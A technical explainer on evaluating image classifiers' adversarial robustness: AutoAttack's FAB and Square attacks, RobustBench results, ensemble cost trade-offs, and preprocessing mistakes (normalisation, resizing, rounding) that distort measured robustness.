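Both APGD attacks use the gradient to increase a loss, so they can both fail on the same network. AutoAttack adds two attacks that search differently. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) still uses gradients, but it has no fixed step size and looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead changes random patches of the image, keeping the changes that help the attack. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

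### FAB: the shortest way across the boundary

Let y be the correct class and t a wrong one. The gap $D(x) = z_t(x) - z_y(x)$ is negative while the network prefers y to t, and it is zero on the boundary between them. If the network were linear, an attacker could calculate the nearest boundary point exactly. FAB, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes it, pretends that the network is linear near the current image $x_k$:

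$$D(x) \approx D(x_k) + w \cdot (x - x_k), \qquad w = \nabla_x D(x_k).$$

The right-hand side equals zero on a hyperplane that approximates the real boundary. The hyperplane's distance from $x_k$ is $|D(x_k)| / \|w\|_1$ in the L∞ norm and $|D(x_k)| / \|w\|_2$ in the L2 norm.

Suppose an image has two pixels on the [0,1] scale, the gap is −0.08 and w is (3, −1). The L∞ distance to the hyperplane is 0.08/4 = 0.02, and moving to the nearest point means raising pixel one by 0.02 and lowering pixel two by 0.02. That is within a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. But if pixel one is already at 1, it can't rise, so pixel two has to fall by 0.08 to close the gap. FAB accounts for these limits when it looks for the nearest point. DeepFool, an older attack built on the same linear approximation, ignores them and then clips the result, which can leave the image short of the hyperplane.

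Each iteration of FAB has four steps:

1. Compute the hyperplane at the current image.
2. Find the change $d_k$ that takes the current image to the nearest point on the hyperplane, and the change d that does the same for the original image x.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two destinations, overshooting both slightly.
4. If the network misclassifies the new image, save it if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original.

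The third step is

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big( (1-\alpha)(x_k + \eta\, d_k) + \alpha\,(x + \eta\, d) \big), \qquad \alpha = \min\left( \frac{\|d_k\|}{\|d_k\| + \|d\|},\; \alpha_{\max} \right).$$

Here η sets the overshoot, α is the weight on the original image's destination, and clipping keeps the pixels in their valid range. In the CIFAR-10 tests, η was 1.05 and $\alpha_{\max}$ was 0.1. The overshoot helps because the real boundary is curved and may lie slightly beyond the hyperplane. The weight α keeps the perturbation small by pulling each step towards the original, and it shrinks when the current image is close to the boundary, where the linear approximation is most accurate. After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between the original and its best adversarial example for a point closer to the original.

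FAB was designed to avoid two failures of PGD: a badly chosen step size and a cross-entropy gradient that rounds to zero. The distance to the hyperplane sets the length of each step, so there is no step size to tune. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes both D and w 100 times larger, so the distance doesn't change. The paper's test of this used a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues with very large logits. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD on cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million lowered this to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2. FAB left 0.3% on the original network.

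On networks without this problem, FAB and PGD are about equally strong under L∞ budgets. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, each tested at five budgets, average robust accuracy was 45.5% under FAB with 100 restarts and 46.1% under PGD with the same number.

The original FAB computes the decision boundary with every wrong class and moves toward the closest one. This requires a gradient for each class, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, FAB-T, which picks one wrong class at the start and computes only the boundary with that class, though any misclassification still counts as a success. With nine target classes, FAB-T was stronger than five restarts of the original on 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein compared, but the original was usually better on MNIST.

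FAB still needs informative gradients. If the network's output jumps as the image changes, the hyperplane is a poor estimate of where the real boundary is.

### Square Attack: random patches and a score

Square Attack needs only the scores that the network returns for each class. It tries to lower the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, which is the CW loss with its sign reversed, and succeeds when the lead becomes negative. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe an L∞ version that works as follows:

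1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. Within it, set each colour channel to +ε or −ε from the original, again at random but with the same sign throughout the square.
3. Run the network on the new image. Keep the change if the lead has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

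Square Attack keeps every pixel value exactly ε above or below the original, except where that would leave the valid range. Successful L∞ attacks usually end up at these extremes, so Square Attack doesn't use queries to test values in between.

A single parameter p, the share of the image that the square covers, controls the schedule. The published schedule for 10,000 queries halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. AutoAttack starts with p = 0.8 and keeps those intervals, but stops after 5,000 queries, before the last two halvings. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the squares start 29 pixels wide, shrink to 7 after 1,000 queries and are 4 pixels wide when the attack stops.

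Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer passes small square filters over the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions, so it can change the filters' outputs the most. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked this on an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet with a budget of 0.05. The attack took 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel, compared with 401 when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs. Without the striped start, the average for squares rose to 91 and the median rose from 11 to 26. On an undefended VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

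The L2 version changes the image differently because a larger change in one place leaves less of the perturbation budget for other pixels. It picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed budget for a stronger pattern in the other.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack to catch models with useless gradients. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against L∞ attacks, has masked gradients under L2 attacks. At an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. A defence called logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training, gave a similar result on MNIST. A single PGD run left 70.6%, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 5.0%, and a single run of Square Attack left 2.6%. PGD could find most of the adversarial examples in the second case, but few testers would run 10,000 restarts.

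When gradients work, Square Attack is usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks. A gradient shows the attacker which way to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, while each Square Attack query only shows whether one random change helped.

### The standard run

AutoAttack's standard version runs the four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that the network still classifies correctly. Melis and colleagues measure cost by counting both forward passes, which compute the network's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. APGD needs one of each per iteration. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and Square needs one forward pass per query. An image that survives everything therefore costs about 9,700 passes:

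| Attack | Setting | Passes per surviving image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

AutoAttack runs the attack that needs the least computation first, so images that are easy to attack drop out after few passes through the model. A more robust model takes longer to test because fewer images drop out early. The nine target classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

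The software has other versions:

- The "plus" version adds untargeted APGD on DLR and untargeted FAB, and gives the untargeted gradient attacks five restarts.
- The "rand" version is for models with a random component. It runs only untargeted APGD on the two losses and averages 20 gradients at every step.
- The L1 version limits the sum of the absolute changes. It uses the same four kinds of attack with starting points and projections made for that norm.

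A reported "AutoAttack accuracy" normally refers to the standard version. Dropping an attack or shortening a run can raise the number, so testers should report any such change.

### Why one success is enough

An attacker with full access can try all four attacks on an image and use whichever works. The robust accuracy is therefore the share of images on which every attack fails. It can't be higher than the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is lower if another attack succeeds on images where the strongest one fails.

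These are some of Croce and Hein's results, with robust accuracy for each attack alone and for all four together. The budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks, except for 0.031 in Xiao and colleagues' case, and 0.3 for MNIST:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
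| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On Wang and Zhang's network, FAB was the best single attack, but the other three broke another 1.84% of the test images. Averaging the four results would give a robust accuracy of 47%, which is meaningless as a measure of security because no attacker would pick an attack at random and give up if it failed. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for averaging this way.

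The network from Xiao and colleagues uses a defence called k-winners-take-all. Each layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch some activations on and others off, making the network's output jump. FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at the network's clean accuracy of 79.28%. The two APGD attacks left at least 32%. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Even that was far too high as an estimate of robustness, because Square Attack alone left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when it was given ten restarts and 10,000 queries instead of 5,000.

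Each of the four attacks is well behind the best on at least one network in the table. Targeted APGD has the smallest worst-case gap. It was at most 12 points behind the best single attack across the 49 networks in the study, while APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to recheck 49 deterministic models, mostly from papers at leading conferences. They used the same settings for every model and did not adapt the attacks to any of the defences. Forty-three of the models had L∞ defences and six had L2 defences.

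AutoAttack's robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in 48 of the 49 cases. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models, so the small differences are not all due to better attacks, but neither explanation could account for a drop of 30 points. In the one exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, while the original paper reported 52.81% using a 200-iteration PGD attack with 180 restarts.

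The corrections changed the ranking of defences. One CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, the highest of the models tested at the same budget, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%. Another fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so it was more robust than both. The most robust models mostly used variations of its training method, often with extra training data.

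Targeted APGD alone found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 45 of the 49 models. FAB-T did so for 39, APGD on cross-entropy for 21, and Square Attack for 17, including all nine MNIST models. A tester in 2020 could therefore have corrected most of the published figures with targeted APGD. The full ensemble mattered most for unusual models, which testers could not reliably identify in advance.

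### Are the last two attacks worth their cost?

Melis and colleagues tested what each attack adds, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They chose three ordinary adversarially trained models and one k-winners-take-all network. The table gives the share of images misclassified as they added each attack, with the average number of passes per image in brackets:

| Attacks so far | Wide ResNet | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT transformer | k-winners network |
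|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% (196) | 38.8% (186) | 40.3% (195) | 64.3% (142) |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% (1,440) | 41.4% (1,260) | 41.8% (1,262) | 75.6% (629) |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% (3,290) | 41.4% (2,859) | 41.9% (2,848) | 75.6% (1,267) |
| + Square | 32.2% (6,683) | 41.4% (5,792) | 41.9% (5,755) | 86.5% (1,818) |

On the three ordinary models, FAB-T and Square together broke one extra image out of 3,000 and multiplied the number of passes by about 4.6. On the k-winners network, Square broke another 10.9% of the images. This gain stayed between 9.6 and 10.9 points when Melis and colleagues switched random starting points and gradient averaging on or off. Those two options made almost no difference on the ordinary models.

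Running all four attacks takes much longer than running only the two APGD attacks. On one GPU, evaluating the XCiT transformer on 1,000 images took about 1 hour and 40 minutes with all four, compared with 23 minutes with the two. At the same rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take almost 17 hours instead of about four.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and using the full ensemble only when the tester suspects gradient masking. This is sensible for comparing many versions of an ordinary adversarially trained network, but risky as a general rule because people who build a model with masked gradients often don't suspect it. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is useful partly because it reveals this problem. If it beats the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably misleading, and AutoAttack's software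 gives a warning.

Testers can get most of that protection with fewer queries by running Square on a random sample of the images that survive APGD. On the k-winners network, Square broke 45% of the images that the other attacks had left, so even 20 images would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If Square can break 3% of the survivors, a tester who samples 100 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For the Wide ResNet and the full test set, that takes half a million queries instead of about 34 million. A sample can easily miss a smaller effect, though, and a published AutoAttack score still requires the full run.

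The case for including FAB is weaker. In this ablation it broke only one additional image across all four models, and it used more passes than both APGD attacks combined. But the ablation includes no network like Wang and Zhang's, where FAB was the best attack. The test covered only four models and one dataset, so it shows that FAB is usually redundant on current adversarially trained models but doesn't rule out exceptions.

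### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It replaced a smaller leaderboard that Croce and Hein kept for AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes separate rankings for different datasets and norms. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The organisers normally run the evaluation themselves, so entrants must provide the trained model as well as a public paper about it.

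The leaderboard accepts only models that AutoAttack can be expected to test well. An entry has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must generally not be zero. This excludes defences that round pixel values before the network sees them.
- It must give the same output every time for the same image. With a randomised model, an attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
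- It must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that the rules bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

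A public ranking based on one fixed test also invites people to design for the test. RobustBench therefore publishes two numbers for each model: its AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported to the organisers. It ranks models by the second. These are some of the top CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in 2026:

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
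| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The top entry comes from a 2024 study of how adversarial training scales, which added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. MeanSparse, an operation that flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features, seems to improve the two networks by 1.6 and 1.0 points under AutoAttack. But both modified networks scored below the originals under APGD with BPDA, which computes gradients by replacing a hard-to-differentiate operation with a smooth approximation. The apparent gain under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that MeanSparse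 makes a network more robust, and ranking by the AutoAttack column alone puts the wrong network first.

Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, 82 have the same figure in both columns. For another 11, a more computationally intensive attack lowered the accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The remaining five differ by between 0.4 and 11.1 points. The k-winners network has the largest gap, as its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts. The agreement for most models is encouraging for AutoAttack, but it may only mean that nobody has tried a better attack on them.

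On ImageNet, the best models keep about 60% accuracy at 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack accuracies for two leaderboard models: 62.3% for a Swin-L transformer and 60.1% for a ConvNeXt-L convolutional network. These figures come from 1,000 validation images, so each has a sampling error of about three points either way. The models' clean accuracies were 79.7% and 78.8%.

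Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models at the budgets above, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. The average CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 53.4%, about 20 points below the leader. Bunzel also points out that the most robust models are less accurate on clean images, which the ranking does not show. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on clean images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%.

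A high rank also gives little evidence of how a model behaves outside its tested budget. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two models' answers. People mostly agreed with one another. Four robust models, including the Swin-L and the ConvNeXt-L, matched individual people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time on images designed to make them disagree with another model, which is no better than chance.

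### Looking for a better or cheaper ensemble

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand in 2020, and other researchers have since looked for better combinations. One difficulty is that papers introducing new attacks compare them with old ones under different conditions. AttackBench, a framework for comparing gradient attacks fairly, counts every forward and backward pass and allows each attack the same total, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains. It also keeps the best adversarial example each attack finds, whereas many code libraries return the last one, even if an earlier one was better.

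AttackBench's first large comparison covered more than 100 implementations of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few were consistently among the best, and some performed badly because of bugs. Adding more attacks to an ensemble may therefore help very little, and a particular library's version of a well-known attack may not work well.

AutoAE (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) builds an ensemble of attacks automatically. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per extra iteration. This avoids spending iterations on an attack that mostly repeats the successes of the others, a problem that Melis and colleagues found in AutoAttack. On 45 defences from RobustBench, the resulting ensembles did at least as well as existing ones in all but one case, and in 29 cases they found a lower robust accuracy than the best known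 at the time. None of the lower figures in RobustBench's current "best known" column for CIFAR-10 comes from AutoAE, so that column shows only the best results that the organisers have listed.

An ensemble built this way depends on the models used to build it. If they all have useful gradients, Square Attack will never be selected, because it breaks few additional images for its 5,000 queries. The ensemble will then be fast and accurate on similar models but may fail on a model without useful gradients, such as a k-winners network. AutoAttack includes redundant attacks partly because the kind of model it will be used on isn't known in advance.

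Some methods save more time by not attacking most models. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models with a quick robustness score called RDI before running full attacks, and reports a typical 30-fold speed-up. On ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the rank correlation between RDI and AutoAttack was 0.82, which means they ranked about 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. That is enough to decide which models to test first. But RDI doesn't give a robust accuracy, so a defender who needs an upper bound on it still has to run the attacks.

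## Matching the attack to the defender's input processing

AutoAttack and MI-FGSM search for inputs that the function supplied by the tester misclassifies. If that function is only the neural network, the result may not apply to the system the defender runs, because most systems alter an image before classifying it. For example, a typical ImageNet network accepts only a small square grid of rescaled numbers, so the system must first decompress, resize and rescale the photograph a user uploads.

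### The preprocessing contract

The preprocessing contract is the exact input a system accepts, together with every step it applies before the network receives the image. If t stands for those steps and f for the network, the system under test is f∘t, which means "apply t, then f". For an ImageNet classifier, t might consist of these steps:

1. Decode the file into whole numbers from 0 to 255, with the colour channels in a fixed order.
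2. Resize the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, and round the results to whole numbers.
3. Cut out the central 224 × 224 pixels.
4. Divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1.
5. Normalise each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation.

The threat model must specify the point in this chain where the budget ε applies. An attacker who uploads photographs changes the values in step 1, while many benchmarks let the attacker change the cropped image after step 4. Both are reasonable, but a robustness figure measured under one may not hold under the other.

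AutoAttack measures ε at the input of the function it receives. *AutoAttack*, the code's documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020), requires that function to take values in [0,1] and return logits. Torchattacks also requires images in [0,1]. Normalisation therefore belongs inside the function, as the model's first step. Croce and colleagues' RobustBench, for example, includes a CIFAR-10 model that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation at the start of every forward pass.

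RAITAP's *Preprocessing*, a documentation page for a model-testing toolkit, describes the same division of work. The data loader resizes and crops the images, and the model normalises them, so gradient attacks work on ordinary pixel values. This setup suits an attacker who changes the cropped image. If the attacker changes the uploaded photograph, the function being attacked must also include resizing and cropping, in a form that gradients can pass through.

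### Errors of scale

For the red channel of ImageNet images, the usual mean and standard deviation are 0.485 and 0.229. Normalisation turns a pixel value x into $v = (x - 0.485)/0.229$. The mean cancels when one image is subtracted from another, so a pixel change of δ becomes δ/0.229. A pixel budget of 8/255 is therefore about 35/255 after normalisation.

If a tester normalises the images first and leaves ε at 8/255, the attack can change a red pixel value by only 8 × 0.229 = 1.8 levels out of 255. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the same mistake allows only 0.9 of a level, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

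These are some of the common mistakes and their effects on the red channel:

| Mistake | Effect | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255 applied to normalised values | The real budget is 1.8/255 | Correct |
| ε = 16/255 applied on a [−1,1] scale | The real budget is 8/255 | Correct |
| Attack clips normalised values to [0,1] | Pixels can change by up to 124 levels | Correct |
| Normalising twice | Network inputs run from −11.4 to 7.7 instead of −2.1 to 2.2 | Much too low |
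| Not normalising at all | Network inputs run from 0 to 1 | Usually too low |

Inception networks commonly take inputs scaled to [−1,1]. The formula 2x − 1 converts pixels from [0,1] to this range and doubles every change, so a pixel budget of 16/255 becomes 32/255.

The first two mistakes are the most dangerous because they make the model look more robust without changing its clean accuracy. Comparing clean accuracy with the published figure catches the last two, and RobustBench's automatic tests do this on 10,000 images for each model. The comparison can also reveal swapped colour channels, which happen easily because the image library OpenCV loads channels as blue, green, red, while most networks expect red, green, blue. A network may still recognise many objects with red and blue swapped, so the drop in accuracy can be small enough to miss.

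Clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 makes a model look less robust than it is. That range corresponds to original red values between 0.485 and 0.714, so clipping turns black and white into shades of grey. The network will probably misclassify many of these images, but most of the images are far outside the perturbation budget.

AutoAttack's log makes it easy to spot when the attack has clipped normalised images. In an example run by Croce and colleagues at ε = 8/255, the log shows a maximum L∞ perturbation of 0.03137, which is the intended budget. Clipping normalised images could raise that maximum to about 2.1, because a black pixel's red value would move from −2.12 to 0. The log doesn't show whether the budget was mistakenly applied to normalised values, since the maximum would still be 0.03137. To catch that error, the tester has to convert the adversarial images back to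 pixel levels and subtract the originals.

When a model scales its colour channels by different amounts, no single L2 limit on the normalised values matches an L2 limit on the pixels. The CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench example divides its red, green and blue channels by 0.2471, 0.2435 and 0.2616. An L2 limit of 0.5 on the normalised values therefore allows a pixel change of about 0.122 if the attacker changes only the green channel and 0.131 if the attacker changes only the blue. An L∞ limit converts exactly if the tester gives each channel its own ε.

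### Surrogates that need different inputs

An MI-FGSM ensemble often combines networks with different preprocessing. VGG-19 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, for example, while Inception v3 takes 299 × 299. The attack should keep one shared image x in ordinary pixel values and give each surrogate its own preprocessing $t_k$:

$$l(x) = \sum_k w_k \, f_k(t_k(x)).$$

Gradients with respect to the shared image x all have the same shape, so they can be added together, unlike gradients at the networks' own inputs, which have different shapes. A single perturbation budget also applies to x.

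Differentiating through each $t_k$ also scales each network's gradient correctly. A network with inputs in [−1,1] contributes a factor of 2 to the gradient, and one that divides by 0.229 contributes a factor of about 4.4. If a tester instead averages the losses of two such networks with the same input size and adds the gradients taken at their inputs, both factors are missing, and the second network has less than half the influence it should have relative to the first. This mistake has almost no effect with only one surrogate, because MI-FGSM uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so code that works well with one network can go wrong when the tester adds another.

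If one surrogate receives images on the wrong scale, the attack can still reach a fairly high success rate using the others, so the error is easy to miss. Measuring each surrogate's clean accuracy through its own $t_k$ would reveal it.

### What resizing does to a perturbation

In bilinear resizing, each new pixel value is a weighted average of nearby old ones. The weights $w_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. If no old value changes by more than ε, then

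$$\Big| \sum_i w_i \delta_i \Big| \le \sum_i w_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon ,$$

so the new value can't change by more than ε either. It may change much less. If a new pixel is the plain average of four old ones, and the attack raises two of those by 8 levels and lowers the other two by 8, the network receives no change at all. An attack that ignores the resizing can lose much of its effect this way.

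Bicubic resizing doesn't have this guarantee, because some of its weights are negative. With one common version of the filter, a change of ε can grow to nearly 1.6ε in the worst case.

The bilinear limit also means that, apart from rounding, true robust accuracy on a benchmark's small images can't be higher than that of the whole system, which accepts full photographs, at the same L∞ budget. Any change to the photograph that fools the system within a budget of ε becomes, after resizing and cropping, a change of at most ε to the small image, and an attacker with access to the small image could have made that change directly.

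This argument fails for L2 budgets, because L2 distance depends on the number of pixels. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of 6.1 on a 224 × 224 colour image and 27.8 on a 1024 × 1024 one. An L2 budget is hard to interpret unless the tester states the image resolution it applies to.

Libraries also implement bilinear resizing differently. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) compared the source code of three of them. OpenCV and TensorFlow averaged two original pixels along each axis, however much they shrank the image. Pillow, which PyTorch systems often use, widened the averaging window in proportion to the reduction. For an image shrunk from 1024 to 224 pixels per side, each new pixel depended on at most 4 original pixels in OpenCV and TensorFlow, but on about 84 in Pillow. A tester who replaces the defender's resizing with a differentiable version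 should therefore run both on some clean images and compare the outputs.

The crop can differ too. RAITAP's example for a ResNet-50 resizes the image to 232 pixels before cropping it to 224, which keeps about 93% of a square image's area. RobustBench's ImageNet example resizes to 256 first, which keeps about 77%. RAITAP records a fingerprint of each custom preprocessing file, so users can tell if the file has changed between runs.

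Croce and colleagues require anyone submitting an ImageNet model to specify how it resizes and crops images. The benchmark applies these steps before the attack, so its 4/255 budget limits changes to the cropped image. Croce and colleagues also warn that even clean accuracy can change slightly with the version of the image library.

RobustBench had a preprocessing error of its own. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues reported that their test on ImageNet-C, a set of images with added noise, blur and similar damage, had been enlarging the images to 256 pixels and then cropping them to 224. The images were already 224 pixels wide, so the crop needlessly removed about 23% of each one. After the fix, the top two models swapped places. The error affected only the ranking for damaged images and none of the AutoAttack results.

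An attack can survive a mismatch in resizing. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a competition paper, tested this by enlarging adversarial images from 299 to 399 pixels, shrinking them to 199 and then restoring them to 299 before classification. White-box attacks succeeded less often, but gradient methods such as MI-FGSM transferred to other networks only slightly less often than before.

### Rounding to eight bits

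White-box attacks produce fractional pixel levels, so saving an adversarial image as an ordinary file changes each value by up to half a level, or 0.5/255.

If the original image came from such a file and the L∞ budget is 8/255, rounding can't push a pixel's change over the budget. A pixel that starts at level 100 must end between 92 and 108, and any value in that range rounds to a whole number within it. The guarantee fails if the original value is a fraction, as it can be after resizing. A value of 100.6 can rise to 108.6, which rounds to 109, a change of 8.4 levels. The guarantee also fails for the budget of 0.031 used in some papers, which is about 7.9 levels, because a change of that size rounds to 8.

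Rounding can also make a perturbation exceed its L2 budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, a rounding error of half a level in every value has an L2 norm of 0.109, more than a fifth of the usual budget of 0.5.

Some code drops the fraction instead of rounding when it converts pixel values to integers. Because computers store most decimals inexactly, a value that should be 108 may come out as 107.99999 and be saved as 107. Some of the pixels the attack raised are then one level too low.

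Rounding pixel values to whole levels can undo a misclassification even when the image stays within the budget. FAB is especially vulnerable because it looks for the closest point across the decision boundary. Rounding also changes MI-FGSM's images. With its usual ten steps of 1.6 levels, a value that rises eight times and falls twice ends 9.6 levels higher and rounds to 10. Square Attack's L∞ images are less likely to be affected because their values are already whole levels when ε is 8/255.

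*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) describes a search that finds two images that differ by a single level in one colour value but receive different labels. The search takes only about 40 queries.

The effect varies between attacks. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) applied mild colour-depth reduction, smoothing and JPEG compression to adversarial images. The Boundary Attack, which keeps its images just across the decision boundary, failed under all three on every dataset. All three had little effect on SimBA, another query attack.

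If a system accepts only ordinary image files, the tester should round the adversarial images, save and reload them, classify them again, and count only those that still fool the system as successful attacks. A failed attack doesn't show that the original input is robust, because an attack that took rounding into account might have found an image that still fools the system after rounding. If the system also accepts fractional values, unrounded images that fool it count as successful attacks.

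### Query attacks on whole systems

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by ignoring the preprocessing t. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with four methods that receive only the predicted class and have to find the decision boundary by trial and error: the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump (HSJA) and, for targeted attacks only, QEBA. They allowed each method 5,000 queries per image and tuned it separately for every kind of preprocessing. They scored each attack by the average L2 size of its changes to 1,000 images, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

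An attack that does not account for preprocessing wastes queries. If the preprocessing t discards the border of an image, or maps several inputs to the same output, many of the changes the attack tries leave the network's input unchanged.

For cropping and resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues avoid this with a bypassing attack. The attacker first shrinks the image to the network's own input size and submits it like that, so the system has nothing left to resize. An ordinary query attack then works directly on the network's input. Afterwards the attacker calculates the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the same small one. If $x_o$ is the full-size original, $x_m$ its resized version, $x_m^{adv}$ the adversarial small image and M the matrix that performs the resizing, the answer is

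$$x_o^{adv} = x_o + M^{+}\,(x_m^{adv} - x_m),$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a standard tool for finding the smallest solution to equations with many solutions.

The bypass doesn't work for rounding or JPEG compression, because their outputs take only certain values. A second method handles these cases by applying the defender's processing, t, to its own trial images before submitting them, so that the search favours changes that survive t. It then backpropagates the estimated gradient through a smooth approximation of t.

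The untargeted HSJA results were:

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize 1024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize 1024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Round to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

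If an attack ignores the crop and spreads its change evenly, the L2 norm grows in proportion to the image's width, so the expected loss is about 14% (256/224 − 1). The measured loss was close to this, between 8% and 16% across all the attacks.

Geometry also explains why even the informed attack makes a larger change under bilinear resizing, 6.0 compared with 3.6 for the bare network. Nearest-pixel resizing copies one old pixel, so the attacker changes only that pixel. A bilinear pixel can depend equally on four old pixels, and the smallest change that raises their average by a given amount raises all four by that amount. This has twice the L2 norm of changing one pixel by the same amount. The weights are usually less even, so a ratio of about 1.7 is plausible.

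More queries did not make the uninformed attacks as effective as the informed ones. In tests with up to 50,000 queries, QEBA's distances levelled off after about 10,000, and the uninformed version's distances stayed larger than the informed version's.

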